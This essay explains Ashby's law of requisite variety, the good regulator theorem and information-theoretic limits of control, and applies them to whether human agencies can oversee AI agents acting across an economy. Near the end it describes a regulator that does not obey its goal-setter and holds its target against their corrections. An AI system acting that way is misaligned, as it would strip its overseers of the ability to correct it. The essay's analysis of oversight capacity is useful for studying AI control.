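# Ashby's law of requisite variety and the human regulation of AI-driven systems

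## The law of requisite variety and its proof

The law of requisite variety is a theorem about regulation, which means keeping something within acceptable limits despite outside disturbances. It restricts what any regulator can achieve. The fewer different responses a regulator has, the more of the disturbance gets through. W. Ross Ashby, a British psychiatrist and director of research at Barnwood House, a mental hospital in Gloucester, published the proof in 1956. He came from medicine to cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. Ashby (1956) described the purpose of *An Introduction to Cybernetics* as finding out how to restore normal function to a sick patient "of fearful complexity".

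Seventy years later, the law has returned in arguments about artificial intelligence. If AI systems come to make a large share of the decisions to produce, trade, price and invest, could people and the institutions they run still regulate the economy, or would the regulators themselves have to be AI systems? Several 2026 papers apply the law to parts of this question. *The CASE Framework* (2026) applies it to companies' oversight of their AI agents, meaning AI systems that take actions towards a goal over many steps with little human direction. *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (2026) applies it to audits of such agents, and *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) to what it would mean for people to lose control of AI. How far the law supports these arguments depends on its exact conditions, which paraphrases often omit.

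### The terms, in a heated house

Suppose a family wants its living room to stay between 19 and 22 degrees. The room's temperature is an *essential variable*, a quantity that must stay within set limits. Body temperature and the solvency of banks are other examples. A *disturbance* is anything that would push the outcome out of its acceptable range if nothing responded to it, such as frost, wind, an open door or a dozen guests. The *regulator* is whatever responds to disturbances to keep outcomes acceptable. Here it is the thermostat with its boiler, but a person, an agency or a written rule can also be one. The *goal-setter* decides which outcomes the regulator must aim at, and in this example is whoever turns the dial to 20. Ashby called the goal-setter the "controller", which can cause confusion because engineers commonly use that word for the regulator.

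*Variety* is the number of distinguishable states, moves or outcomes in a set. A boiler with four settings has a variety of four. Ashby often preferred to use the base-2 logarithm of this number, measured in bits, so four settings are two bits and eight are three. The number of bits is the number of yes-or-no questions needed to identify one member of the set. Variety also depends on the observer and the observer's purpose. A visitor who distinguishes only "cold", "fine" and "hot" finds three temperatures where a laboratory thermometer would show hundreds.

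The boiler does not have to respond to a gust of wind if thick walls absorb it. This passive absorption is called *buffering*. Ashby contrasted the tortoise, whose shell reduces the effect of all kinds of bites and blows to very little, with the fencer, who wears no armour and has to meet each thrust with the right parry. People can also reduce the variety that reaches the regulator by filtering, summarising or forbidding, which is called *attenuation*. An example is a house rule that the front door stays shut in January.

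In these terms, a good regulator stops the variety in disturbances from reaching the outcome. Ashby imagined a buyer who tests two water baths for a day and compares their temperature records. The first bath's temperature wanders, and the buyer could work out from its record when someone had added cold water or left a window open. The second bath is the better purchase because its record is nearly flat and contains no information about what happened to the bath that day.

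### The game and the proof

To find what all regulators have in common, Ashby described a game in which two players, D and R, use a table of letters. D moves first and picks a row. R sees the row and picks a column. The letter where the row and column cross is the outcome, and R wins if it is the letter R was aiming for. D stands for the disturbance, R for the regulator, and the table for everything the regulator cannot change.

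| D's move | α | β | γ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | b | a | c |
| 2 | a | c | b |
| 3 | c | b | a |

Suppose R's goal is the outcome *a*. R plays β if D picks row 1, α if D picks row 2, and γ if D picks row 3. This produces *a* every time, and R could just as easily produce *b* every time, or *c*. If a goal-setter tells R to produce *a*, then *b*, then *c*, and R obeys, those outcomes will appear in that order whatever D does. Perfect regulation by R therefore gives the goal-setter complete control of the outcome, even if the goal-setter knows nothing about D's moves.

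Most tables are less favorable to R. To get a general result, Ashby excluded tables that make R's game too easy by considering only those in which no column contains the same outcome twice. Under this restriction, if R always makes the same move, every change in D's move changes the outcome, so nothing in the situation absorbs disturbances by itself. The table below shows Ashby's example of nine rows and three columns, with the columns reordered, which makes no difference to the game.

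| D's move | α | β | γ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | k | f | f |
| 2 | f | k | e |
| 3 | a | m | k |
| 4 | b | b | b |
| 5 | c | c | q |
| 6 | m | h | h |
| 7 | d | j | d |
| 8 | j | a | p |
| 9 | h | l | n |

R now has to commit to one reply for each row and wants as few different outcomes as possible. Suppose R starts with the *k* in row 1, under α. Column α cannot contain another *k*, so R must switch to column β to get *k* in row 2, and to column γ to get it in row 3. All three columns' only *k* has then been used, so row 4 requires a different letter. In any table of this kind, an outcome occurs at most once in each column, so with c columns it can cover at most c rows. If there are r rows, R therefore needs at least r/c different outcomes, which here is 9/3, or three.

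Three is only a lower bound on the number of distinct outcomes, and R cannot reach it in this table. Row 4 contains only *b*. Row 5 contains only *c* and *q*, which occur in no other row. Rows 1, 7 and 9 have no letter in common with one another, so each needs a different outcome, which brings the minimum to five. R can achieve five by obtaining *k* in rows 1 to 3, *b* in row 4, *c* in row 5, *h* in rows 6 and 9, and *j* in rows 7 and 8. Enough variety in the responses is thus necessary for regulation but not sufficient, because the responses must also suit the disturbances that occur.

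The game lets R see D's move before the outcome is settled, but many regulators lack this advantage. A thermostat, for example, responds to an open door only after the room has begun to cool. Ashby showed that a regulator that works from errors alone can never be perfect, because its only information comes from the deviation it is meant to remove. *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System* (Conant and Ashby, 1970) illustrates the difference with a cow. A centre in the cow's brain raises heat production after the blood has cooled. But when experimenters drive icy air past the cow, its brain temperature rises without falling first, because nerves in the skin have already detected the cold air.

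### In bits, and as a limit on communication

With logarithms, division turns into subtraction. Write V(D), V(R) and V(O) for the varieties of the disturbances, the responses and the outcomes, all in bits. Then

V(O) ≥ V(D) − V(R).

In the table above, D has a variety of log₂ 9, or about 3.17 bits, and R has log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits, so the outcome's variety is at least 1.58 bits. If V(D) is fixed and R already plays as well as the table allows, only more variety in R can reduce the outcome's variety further, which Ashby put as "variety can destroy variety".

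Counting treats a daily disturbance and a once-a-century one alike. Entropy, the measure that Claude Shannon introduced in the 1940s for the theory of communication, takes frequency into account. It is the sum of −p log p over all the possibilities, where p is the probability of each. When all are equally likely it equals the plain logarithm of their number, and otherwise it is smaller. Let H(D), H(R) and H(E) be the entropies of the disturbance, the response and the essential variable, and let H(R|D) be the uncertainty that remains about the response once one knows the disturbance. The ban on repeats within a column becomes H(E|R) ≥ H(D|R): with R's move fixed, the outcome is at least as uncertain as the disturbance. It follows that

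H(D) + H(R|D) = H(R) + H(D|R) ≤ H(R) + H(E|R) ≤ H(R) + H(E).

The equality holds because each side is the joint entropy of D and R. The last step holds because knowledge of R cannot, on average, add to the uncertainty about E. Moving H(R) to the other side gives

H(E) ≥ H(D) + H(R|D) − H(R).

When a fixed rule determines the response from the disturbance, H(R|D) is zero and the formula has the same form as before, H(E) ≥ H(D) − H(R). The extra term matters when no such rule exists. A regulator that picks at random among a hundred responses has a high H(R), but its H(R|D) is just as high and the two cancel, because variety in the responses lowers the bound on H(E) only to the extent that they depend on the disturbance.

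In its entropy form, the law is close to a result of Shannon's. Ashby (1991), in *Requisite Variety and Its Implications for the Control of Complex Systems*, a reprint of a 1958 paper, recalled that he found the law in biology first and noticed the connection later. Shannon's Theorem 10 concerns a message damaged by noise and a second channel that carries the data for repairing it. As quoted in Principia Cybernetica Web's *Shannon's Tenth Theorem*, it states that a correction channel with capacity equal to the missing information can remove all but an arbitrarily small fraction of the errors, and that a channel with less capacity cannot. Ashby matched noise with disturbance and the correction channel with the regulator. In regulation, the message has zero entropy, because the regulator has to "transmit" constancy. A regulator's *channel capacity*, the most information it can take in and act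 on in a given time, therefore limits its power to regulate.

One of Ashby's exercises applies this limit to a general facing ten enemy divisions, each of which can manoeuvre with a variety of a million bits a day, or ten million bits in total. Ten signallers report to the general, each sending 60 letters a minute for eight hours a day, at two bits a letter. Together they deliver 576,000 bits a day, less than six per cent of the total. Better intelligence would not be enough, because the general can dictate only 360,000 bits of orders a day, at 500 bits a minute for twelve hours. The exercise asks about complete regulation, in which every one of the ten million bits matters. A general who only has to hold a bridge would need to regulate less of that variety.

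### Buffers and tolerances

The ban on repeated outcomes made the proof short, and real situations break it all the time. Ashby had an example of this too, with five disturbances and four responses (the first and last columns have changed places):

| D's move | α | β | γ | δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a | d | a | b |
| 2 | d | d | a | a |
| 3 | a | a | a | d |
| 4 | b | b | a | d |
| 5 | d | a | b | d |

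R's goal is again *a*. Column γ gives *a* in four of the five rows, so R can play γ unless D picks row 5, when R plays β instead. With these two responses, R gets *a* against all five disturbances.

The theorem needs only a small change to cover such tables. If an outcome may occur up to k times in a column, it can serve up to k rows per column and kc rows altogether. R then needs at least r/(kc) outcomes, or in bits

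V(O) ≥ V(D) − log k − V(R).

The term log k measures buffering, which is how much the situation absorbs without help from the regulator, as thick walls do for a house. In the five-row table k is 4, so with two columns in use r/(kc) is 5/8. There is always at least one outcome, so the bound adds no restriction in this case.

Tolerance works in much the same way. The family in the heated house does not insist on 20.0 degrees; anything from 19 to 22 will do. Suppose that m different outcomes are acceptable. R can keep within them against every disturbance only if r/(kc) is no greater than m, which gives

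V(R) ≥ V(D) − log k − log m.

Take the nine-row table once more, where k is 1. If a single outcome is acceptable, R needs nine columns. If three are acceptable, three columns could in principle be enough, though in Ashby's table they are not. With the five outcomes *b*, *c*, *h*, *j* and *k* all acceptable, R's three moves hold the line against nine disturbances without a single failure. (One should not count the same slack twice. If an observer lumps all the tolerable outcomes together as "fine", the tolerance already shows up as repeats within the columns and belongs in k, and m is then 1.)

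Another of Ashby's exercises illustrates tolerance without any mathematics. A butler knows that one of three guests is coming to dinner, but not which one. Mr A drinks only sherry or wine, Mrs B only gin or brandy, and Mr C only red wine, brandy or sherry. The cellar holds whisky, gin and sherry. Sherry suits Mr A and Mr C, and gin suits Mrs B, so two drinks are enough for three possible guests.

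### Why the popular wording is too strong

Many writers say the law requires a regulator to have at least as much variety as the system it regulates. In Principia Cybernetica Web's *The Law of Requisite Variety*, Heylighen and Joslyn quote a version that requires the control system to have at least as much variety as the perturbations. They reject it as untrue in general because it leaves out buffering. *The Agent Use of Agent Beings* (2026), a paper on the design of AI agents, gives a more demanding version, in which a regulator with a smaller "state space" than its environment cannot neutralise all disturbances. This version compares the regulator with all the states of the environment instead of with the disturbances.

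The regulator has to match only the variety of the disturbances that would still push the essential variable out of range despite buffering and tolerance, which is much less than the total variety present. The furniture in a house, for example, can be arranged in millions of ways, but almost none of them affects the temperature. In one of Ashby's exercises, a source of disturbance produces 5 bits a second, but the outcome would vary at only 2 bits a second if the regulator were idle. The channel from the disturbance to the regulator then needs a capacity of at least 2 bits a second, and the other 3 can be ignored. *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* reflects this in its wording, which refers to the variety "that must be compensated".

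The number of transactions in an AI-driven economy therefore does not by itself show that human regulators are helpless. Someone must also show how many of the differences between those transactions matter to the solvency of banks, or to whatever else people want to protect. That number could be small or enormous, and no theorem determines which. Ashby treated regularities in the disturbances, and regulators that build other regulators, as further ways to close the gap between a regulator's variety and that of the disturbances.

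On the regulator's side, the popular wording errs in the opposite direction and is too lenient. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* distinguishes intrinsic variety, what a system can do, from *effective variety*, what it will do, and ties Ashby's law to effective variety. A heating system may have the power to warm the room and still fail because its settings never use that power, or because the heat arrives too late. The proof supports this reading, since c can count only the columns that R's strategy uses. For an agency that has twenty legal powers but has only ever exercised two, c should be two.

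### What kind of law it is

No experiment, invention or new kind of circuit could refute the theorem, which Ashby said "owes nothing to experiment". It concerns which arrangements of letters in a rectangular table are possible, and it is true in the same way that four objects can form a square and three cannot. Ashby also admitted that the law hardly needs stating in simple cases. For example, a press photographer who has to deal with twenty subjects, each needing a different exposure and distance, obviously needs a camera with at least twenty settings. Ashby thought the law would be useful in very large systems, where intuition fails.

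Dewhurst (1991) objected to this immunity to evidence in *The Status of Requisite Variety*, calling the concept a "limited tautology" and not a generally applicable law. Dewhurst argued that people who treat it as an empirical truth overlook a wide class of phenomena that contradict it, and may miss options when they design a controller. Dewhurst still accepted requisite variety as one strategy among others for specific control situations.

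The charge of tautology does not weaken the proof, since the conclusion of every theorem is already contained in its premises. It is a good objection to careless use of the law, however, because all the empirical content lies in the table: what the disturbances are, which responses exist, what outcome each pairing produces, and how much the surroundings absorb. Anyone who says that regulators must fail "by Ashby's law" is making a factual claim about such a table, usually without having written it down. A designer who believes that only more responses will help may also overlook thicker walls, wider limits, or a ban on the disturbance.

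*From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* argues that an audit carried out at a single point in time cannot be the only check on a fleet of AI agents that choose their own paths, because the agents keep producing new behaviour after the audit. The paper does not count varieties and, more openly than most, describes its argument as "an application, not an information-theoretic proof", which is also true of nearly every use of the law outside engineering.

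A regulator does not need a separate response for every disturbance. Heylighen and Joslyn give the example of a bacterium, which looks for food and avoids poisons with only two actions, raising or lowering the rate of its random movements. These two actions are enough for it to survive in a complicated environment with many different dangers and opportunities.

A later chapter of Ashby's *An Introduction to Cybernetics* contains material for a reply. It describes regulators that hunt at random and stick when they find something acceptable, and a telephone selector that searches for a free line in a fixed order. The selector gets one bit from each line, engaged or disengaged, and stops at the first free one. With ten lines, there are 1,023 patterns in which at least one line is free. The selector has only ten resting positions, yet it finds a free line in every one of these patterns. The popular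 wording of the law would require 1,023 responses. The buffered theorem does not, because any free line will do and each line is free in 512 of the patterns. With k = 512 and c = 10, r/(kc) is about 0.2.

The bacterium is a counterexample to the popular wording and to the unqualified slogan that only variety can destroy variety. It is consistent with the buffered inequality, which Heylighen and Joslyn state themselves. Hunting takes time, though. To find one card in a shuffled pack of 52, a person turns over 26.5 cards on average when going through the pack in order, and 52 when drawing at random and putting each wrong card back. A bacterium can usually recover from a few moves in the wrong direction, but the fencer cannot, and regulation by trial and error is of little use wherever the first bad outcome does lasting harm.

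### The good regulator theorem

Writers who cite the law often cite a second theorem with it, that every good regulator of a system must contain a model of that system. *The CASE Framework*, for instance, presents this theorem as a sharpening of Ashby's law. If the theorem held in the everyday sense of "model", human regulators of an AI-driven economy would need something like a working replica of that economy, and many people would conclude that regulation is hopeless.

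Conant and Ashby proved something more modest. Their regulator responds to the state of a system, and the state and response together determine the outcome. They call regulation successful when the entropy of the outcome is as low as possible. Suppose that a successful regulator sometimes produces one outcome and sometimes another when the system is in the same state. It could lower the entropy by shifting its choices towards whichever of the two is already likelier overall, so it was not optimal. Each state must therefore lead to a single outcome. If several responses produce that outcome, the regulator can drop all but one of them without raising the entropy. This leaves a rule that assigns one response to each state of the system, which is what Conant and Ashby meant by a model.

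The title overstates the result. Conant and Ashby conceded that some optimal regulators are not models, but dismissed those as "unnecessarily complex". *A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem*, an online exposition for readers in AI safety, points out that the rule may assign the same response to every state. If D never picked row 5 in Ashby's five-row table, R could play γ every time and always get *a*. R would then be a perfect regulator by the theorem's standard, though nobody would say that it had a model of anything. Low entropy is also an odd measure of success, since a thermostat that reliably holds a room at 350°F achieves it. Finally, the proof assumes that the regulator has perfect information about the system's state.

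Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, accept that the 1970 paper does not prove what its title claims, and they prove a replacement. They count an agent as a good regulator if there are starting conditions from which agent and environment together never leave the acceptable states. An observer can consistently describe any such agent as holding beliefs about its environment and updating them based on what it senses. The replacement covers every good regulator, but the model is part of the observer's description and may be trivial. Neither theorem shows that a regulator must understand the system in any rich sense. Understanding may well help, but that has to be shown for each particular system.

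### What one bit of information can achieve

The 1970 paper still has a place in the canon. Crutchfield, in *Requisite Complexity*, a commentary on it for a collection of foundational papers in complexity science, connects it to later work in nonlinear dynamics and information theory. One result from that later work is more useful for judging regulators than the good regulator theorem, because it puts a price on information. Touchette and Lloyd, in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, compared a controller that acts blindly (open-loop control) with one that first observes the system (closed-loop control). Let ΔH be the entropy that a controller removes from the system, and let I be the information that the controller gathers about the system's state. Then

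ΔH(closed) ≤ ΔH(open) + I.

Each bit of observation allows the controller to remove at most one more bit of uncertainty than the best blind action would have removed.

Their simplest example is a system with two equally likely states, 0 and 1, and a controller that can either leave the state alone or flip it. If the controller acts without knowing the state, it cannot reduce the uncertainty, because 0 and 1 remain equally likely whether or not it flips. If it first learns the state, which takes one bit of information, it can flip a 1 and leave a 0 alone, so the system always ends in 0 and its uncertainty falls by exactly one bit.

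The blind term can also be large. A controller depends wholly on information only when its actions keep different states different, as flipping does. Other actions force many states into one. Turning off the main switch of a house, for example, turns off every appliance, and the person who does it need not know which were running. In Ashby's table, such an action would be a column with the same letter in every row. Actions like this can regulate a system that nobody understands in detail, provided that people can accept the state they force on it.

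Controlling an unstable system also requires a minimum rate of incoming information. In a chaotic process, small differences grow at every step, so a controller's uncertainty about the state grows too, by an average factor of 2^λ per step. Touchette and Lloyd showed that if every available action leaves the process chaotic, the controller must take in at least λ bits per step to keep its uncertainty from increasing, where λ is the smallest growth exponent among those actions. If the uncertainty doubles each second, the controller needs only one bit per second, but one that observes the process once an hour falls 3,600 bits behind between observations.

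## Ashby's own case of a small regulator and a very large system

The general with ten signallers was an exercise, but Ashby meant the limit to apply to real rulers too. He wrote that Hitler's control over Germany, commonly said to be total, amounted to "just 1 man-power, and no more" so far as regulation was concerned. He added that this claim would have to be tested in the future, and that its chief virtue for now was that it was "exact and uncompromising".

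One man-power is about 10 bits a second, based on the estimate in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024) of how fast a person can take in information and act on it. A dictator who kept this up for sixteen hours a day would make about 210 million bits of choices in a year. In a country of 70 million people, that is three bits per inhabitant, enough to pick one of eight options for each of them once a year.

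A dictator can keep millions of people indoors with a one-sentence curfew order. The order can be that short because it treats everybody alike. If the midwife may go out and the burglar may not, the police officer on the corner has to tell them apart. The control over who walks the streets that night is then much greater than one man-power, but the police exert most of it.

Ashby returned to the problem in his chapter on very large systems, where an economist tries to prevent a slump, an ecologist tries to contain an infection, and a psychotherapist tries to regulate a sick brain about as large as the therapist's own. He argued that these tasks are hard because of the variety of the disturbances, not size as such. Variety tends to grow with the number of parts because each part may start in an unknown state and may be open to outside influences. If the channel capacity of the regulator, R,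 is fixed, the law sets an absolute limit to what it can achieve, "no matter how R is re-arranged internally". Neither the ecologist nor the economist can do everything, but the ecologist may decide to fight viruses and leave the bacteria alone, and the economist may decide which aspect of the economy to look after.

An agency that uses a tenth of its capacity can still gain a great deal from reorganisation, such as a better filing system. Ashby compared the would-be regulator to a statistician after Ronald Fisher had proved that any set of data yields only a limited amount of information. The job is to get as close as possible to the maximum, which cannot be exceeded however clever the method.

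### Ways around a fixed capacity

The easiest solution is to lower the standard, which Ashby called "somewhat trivial". This helps little when the gap is wide, since doubling the number of acceptable outcomes saves the regulator at most one bit per disturbance. How far people can lower the standard also depends on how the individual outcomes combine. Winning once is a good result for somebody with three lottery tickets, but one acquittal is not enough for somebody tried for murder three times.

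Adding officials enlarges the regulator. Ashby said that one must never forget this method, but he did not discuss it further. Doubling the number of officials at best doubles the regulator's capacity, because officials who share a task spend part of their time telling each other what they have done.

Ashby was far more interested in *constraint*, a regularity that makes the variety of the disturbances smaller than it first appears. For a regulator that cannot grow and has no other method, he called finding a constraint the "only hope". His main example is repetition. Suppose that only three things ever happen to a water bath: a draught cools it, sunshine warms it, or somebody puts a cold object into it. Over 400 such events there are 3⁴⁰⁰ possible histories, or about 634 bits, and a regulator that had to prepare for each history as a whole would fail. But it needs only a three-line rule,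 with one response for each kind of event, as long as no fourth kind occurs. There are only 27 ways to assign one of three responses to each of three events, so picking the right rule takes less than five bits. An observatory preparing for a supernova, which its director may see once in a lifetime, has no such repetition to exploit.

Another helpful regularity is that most large systems are *reducible*, Ashby's term for a system made of parts that do not affect one another. He imagined a machine with 50 dials, each with 25 positions, where only one combination is right. There are about 10⁷⁰ combinations, too many to try. But if each dial affects only its own part, and one can see when that part runs properly, at most 1,250 trials are needed. Ashby thought that people take this property for granted because the world around them has so much of it. In a room without it, turning the page of a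 book might change the lights, start the table moving and alter the speed of the clock, and no organised life could persist.

Searching by groups shortens the work in a similar way. Ashby estimated that the visible universe contains about 10⁷³ atoms. To find one particular atom, a device that tested a million a second would need a number of centuries too long to write across the page. A searcher who could find out each second which half of the remaining atoms contained the right one would finish in just over four minutes, but this requires a way to test half the atoms in the universe at once. For an economy, the equivalent is a total that shows which half of the accounts contains the error, and whether such a total exists depends on how people keep the accounts.

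How far an economy is reducible to independent parts is also a question of fact. Two bakeries in distant towns can fail or prosper separately, but when two banks have lent to each other, the fortunes of one affect the other. A regulator that divides the work among departments as if the system were reducible will miss the effects that the parts have on each other.

### A regulator that builds a regulator

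When disturbances repeat, whoever needs the regulation can either respond to each one in person or build a machine that does so from then on. Ashby treated the building as communication from maker to machine. The maker has to select the regulator from all the things that the same parts might have become, and the amount of selection can be measured in bits. He suggested imagining that the maker gives all the instructions by telephone, so that the information sent can be counted.

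Suppose a water bath needs correcting 100 times a day, each time by either a little heat or a little cooling. Each correction takes one bit, which adds up to 36,500 bits a year. The owner could probably supply them but would find it inconvenient. If selecting and assembling a thermostat takes 1,000 bits, the thermostat then supplies the 36,500 bits a year, about 36 times what the owner put in. It matches the owner's 1,000 bits after ten days. This is *two-stage regulation*, in which a first regulator makes or chooses a second one that can have more capacity than the first.

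The figure of 1,000 bits is Ashby's assumption, and he admitted there might be no gain. If every correction needed its own rule, the maker would have to put all 36,500 corrections into the machine one by one, which would save no work over controlling the bath by hand all year.

In Ashby's other example, which comes closer to government, twenty men have to keep two thousand rooms at a constant temperature and humidity. Each room has controls, but the weather changes too often for twenty men to keep going from room to room. If they have machines that they can turn into air-conditioners and maintain, they can become mechanics and may be able to do the task. Each mechanic then looks after a hundred machines. If each machine needs attention once in a hundred days, a mechanic has about one repair a day, but if each needs attention every hour, the men are worse off than before. The arrangement replaces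 the variety of the weather with the variety of the breakdowns, which people can hope to make much smaller, but the mechanics' capacity is still limited. Ashby remarked that a doctor who keeps the mechanics healthy might claim to regulate the rooms at a third level.

### Where the extra capacity comes from

Ashby used the idea of *supplementation* to explain how the thermostat can seem to create capacity out of nothing, which is impossible under the law. The maker supplies part of the necessary selection and other sources supply the rest. For example, a husband who wants a car decides that it must cost less than £1,000, his wife narrows the choice to two models, and a coin toss decides between them. Dividing the selection this way doesn't reduce the total required. Picking one card from a pack of 52 takes 5.7 bits, so if one person supplies two bits and another three, somebody or something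 must still supply the remaining 0.7.

With the thermostat, the thermometer is the main source. It passes the water temperature directly to the switch, so the owner never has to read it. The parts' designers and manufacturers are another source. Under the law, the thermostat's own capacity, which is at least 36,500 bits a year, limits what it can do. The law does not specify how much the owner must know or do. Ashby compared this with the conservation of energy. A crane driver's hand supplies almost none of the power that lifts a locomotive, but this breaks no law of physics because coal or oil supplies the rest. The crane's designer has to remember that the power comes from elsewhere, but the driver can forget it while loading.

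In Ashby's most extreme example, voltage fluctuations reach an apparatus hundreds of times a second, far too fast for its owner to correct. From a catalogue offering a television set, a voltage stabiliser and a frequency changer, the owner orders the stabiliser. By choosing one item from three, a selection of about 1.6 bits, the owner obtains a regulator that will deal with billions of fluctuations. Ashby conceded that the owner's dependence on the manufacturer was "blatant", though no more so than the crane driver's dependence on a supply of power.

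The person who makes the final choice can contribute very little of the selection, as an exercise about a penny stamp shows. The stamp consists of 15,000 dots, each with one of ten intensities, so selecting one stamp from all the possible ones takes almost 50,000 bits. The Queen chooses from only three designs and so supplies 1.6 bits. The artists who drew up the shortlist did nearly all of the selection. People who order a regulator from a catalogue are in the Queen's position, because most of the selection was done before they chose.

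Ashby thought that mammals had used two-stage regulation long before engineers did. Genes build a simpler regulator instead of specifying the adult brain in detail. That regulator then shapes the brain using what the environment supplies, and the adult ends up with more regulatory capacity than the genes could have specified. Ashby had no figures for this, but Zheng and Meister put the human genome at no more than 6 × 10⁹ bits, and what a person could learn in a hundred years without sleep at about 3 × 10¹⁰. Both are deliberate overestimates. Taken at face value, they allow experience to contribute up to five times as much as the genes.

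### A thousand officials and a billion actions

An example with invented quantities shows what these ideas mean for people who regulate machines. A public agency employs a thousand officials, each of whom works 2,000 hours a year and handles 10 bits a second. AI agents in the economy take a billion actions a day. Each action is one of 100 equally likely kinds, so it carries 6.6 bits.

| | Bits a year |
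|---|---|
| What a thousand officials can handle | 7.2 × 10¹⁰ |
| All actions, 100 equally likely kinds | 2.4 × 10¹² |
| All actions, if 99 per cent are of one kind | 5.4 × 10¹⁰ |
| Only one action in a thousand | 2.4 × 10⁹ |

The officials fall short by a factor of about 34. They have a fiftieth of a second for each action.

Much of the argument here depends on the rate of 10 bits a second, which Zheng and Meister, neuroscientists at the California Institute of Technology, obtained by counting only differences that matter to a task. Meister described it to The Transmitter, a neuroscience news site, as the number of binary decisions a person can make in a second. An advanced typist produces ten characters a second, and English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit. To show that slow fingers don't explain the low rate, Zheng and Meister looked at people who study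 a Rubik's cube and then solve it blindfolded. One champion took in the 65 bits that describe the cube in 5.5 seconds, or 11.8 bits a second. Other tasks in their survey range from about 5 bits a second for memorising binary digits to between 30 and 50 for recognising objects. *Comparison of Point-and-Click Performance Between the Brainfingers BCI and the Mouse* reports a separate experiment in which people pointing with a computer mouse reached between 4.8 and 6.4 bits a second.

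Many of these people were champions or experts. In a Finnish study described by The New York Times (2024), the average volunteer typed 51 words a minute, or about 4 bits a second by the same reckoning. Ten bits a second for 2,000 hours is therefore a generous estimate for the officials. Even if they could keep up 50 bits a second all year, they would handle less than a sixth of the total.

Critics object mostly to what the figure leaves out. Britton Sauerbrei, a neuroscientist at Case Western Reserve University, told The New York Times that counting the unconscious signals people use to stand, walk or recover from a stumble would raise the rate enormously. He still found the argument "pretty airtight" for conscious tasks. Officials who read reports and decide cases do conscious work, so his objection hardly affects the example.

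Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, points out that the rate covers only high-level choices. Turning one face of a cube takes a single choice, and trained movements, touch and the cube's mechanism carry it out. A short sentence can likewise convey a great deal between people who share a language and a history. These are examples of supplementation. When an official writes "suspend the licence", the choice may be worth only a few bits, but clerks, courts and the licence-holder's habits turn it into thousands of separate acts. The consequences of officials' choices can therefore amount to much more than 7.2 × 10¹⁰ bits, though the officials cannot distinguish more cases than that number of bits allows.

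To close the gap by hiring, the agency would need about 34,000 officials in all, and more once it allowed for the time they spend dealing with one another. It could also look for a constraint. If 99 per cent of the actions are of one routine kind and the rest are spread evenly over the other 99 kinds, the average action carries only 0.15 bits, and the yearly total falls within the officials' capacity. But they would still receive a billion actions a day. To benefit from the constraint, they need something that picks out the exceptions and reports only those.

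Suppose a filter passes one action in a thousand. The officials receive a million actions a day, which carry at most 2.4 × 10⁹ bits a year, and have about twenty seconds for each. They can manage this, but the filter has to examine all of the billion actions. An office that passed on every thousandth action without looking at any would catch only about one harmful action in a thousand. To catch most of them, the filter must distinguish harmful actions from harmless ones, which requires looking at both. The filter therefore faces the variety that was too much for the officials.

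The load is small for a machine, at about 77,000 bits a second around the clock. Zheng and Meister note that people become anxious when their home network drops below 100 million bits a second. Teams of people doing the same work in shifts would need 7,700 at their desks at any moment. (The example makes the filter's job look easier than it is, because it assumes that each action arrives with its kind already marked. Real actions come as contracts, messages and payments, and working out which kind each one belongs to may be most of the work.) Zheng and Meister take the difference in speed as a reason for people to withdraw. They write that once roads suit machines that process information at kilobits a second, people will be advised to stay out, "just as snails should avoid the highways". Their argument holds for drivers, but a passenger only has to name the destination, which takes a few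 bits however fast the car processes information. They make the same point about a paralysed patient, who can steer a robotic exoskeleton with a few spoken words if the robot works out the movements.

The filter now regulates 999 million actions a day by letting them all through. If 100,000 of the day's billion actions are harmful and the filter misses one per cent of these, 1,000 harmful actions a day take effect without any official having seen them. Officials who looked for these misses by randomly sampling the actions the filter let through would have to check about a million for each one they found, as many as the filter sends them in a day. Watching the outcomes that people care about would take far less work, as a mechanic looks at the thermometer in the room instead of following every move of the air-conditioner. That works if the harm shows up in an outcome somebody measures, and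 early enough to do something about it.

Adding up bits also hides differences in scale. *A Formal Definition of Scale-dependent Complexity* (2022) generalises Ashby's law so that a system must match the relevant variety of its environment at every scale, and describes a trade-off between freedom at small scales and freedom at large ones. A thousand officials who decide separate cases have plenty of variety for small disturbances. But a panic that hits every bank on the same morning calls for a joint response, and if the officials can act together only by all doing the same thing, they have roughly the variety of one official. *An Information-Theoretic Formalism for Multiscale Structure in Complex Systems* (2014) points out, however, that a coarse description can be enough for responding to large-scale changes. For example, a regulator can see that depositors are queuing outside every branch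 without examining a billion records.

### The goal-setter and the obedient regulator

Ashby's chapter on the law suggests that the makers of the second regulator can have complete control of the outcome even if it does nearly all the regulating. A perfect regulator, like the one in his first game, gives that control to whoever sets its goal. On this view, a stronger regulator benefits whoever gives it orders.

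The goal-setter needs a channel to the regulator. In one of Ashby's exercises, the outcome would vary at 2 bits a second if the regulator did nothing, and the goal-setter wants to dictate it at 20 bits a second. The line from goal-setter to regulator must then carry at least 20 bits a second, and the line from the regulator to the rest of the system at least 22, since it carries both the orders and the corrections. People can't change their minds that fast, but few goals change every second. A family that sets the thermostat to 20 degrees for the winter sends it almost nothing, and the thermostat can still respond as often as the weather requires. A slow goal-setter can therefore direct a very fast regulator if the goals are stable and short enough to state. But a goal like "keep the economy healthy" may take a great many bits to spell out, and whoever fills in what the goal-setter left unsaid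 has chosen part of the goal.

The argument also assumes a controller "whom R must obey", and Ashby derived the rest from that assumption. The theorem gives no reason why a regulator should take its target from one source rather than another. If the regulator doesn't obey the controller, the same mathematics works against the controller, because a perfect regulator holds the outcome at its target against everything else that acts on the system. For example, if a landlord has locked a flat's thermostat at 24 degrees and the tenant opens a window to cool the room, the boiler burns harder. The open window is a disturbance to be counteracted, just as frost is, and the better the thermostat works, the less the tenant can change the temperature.

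It is easy to see who controls a thermostat, and Ashby's mechanics could likewise assume that they would be able to open up an air-conditioner and adjust it. Ashby expected that people could build a regulator whose capacity far exceeded their own, but he left open how they would make sure that they could still adjust it. He argued that solving problems is largely, perhaps entirely, a matter of appropriate selection, and that selection can be amplified. If a talking machine persistently gave correct answers to difficult problems, people could hardly deny that it behaved as a highly intelligent being would. In the same year he published "Design for an Intelligence-Amplifier", which the online notebook *W. Ross Ashby, 1903–1972* lists among his recommended works.

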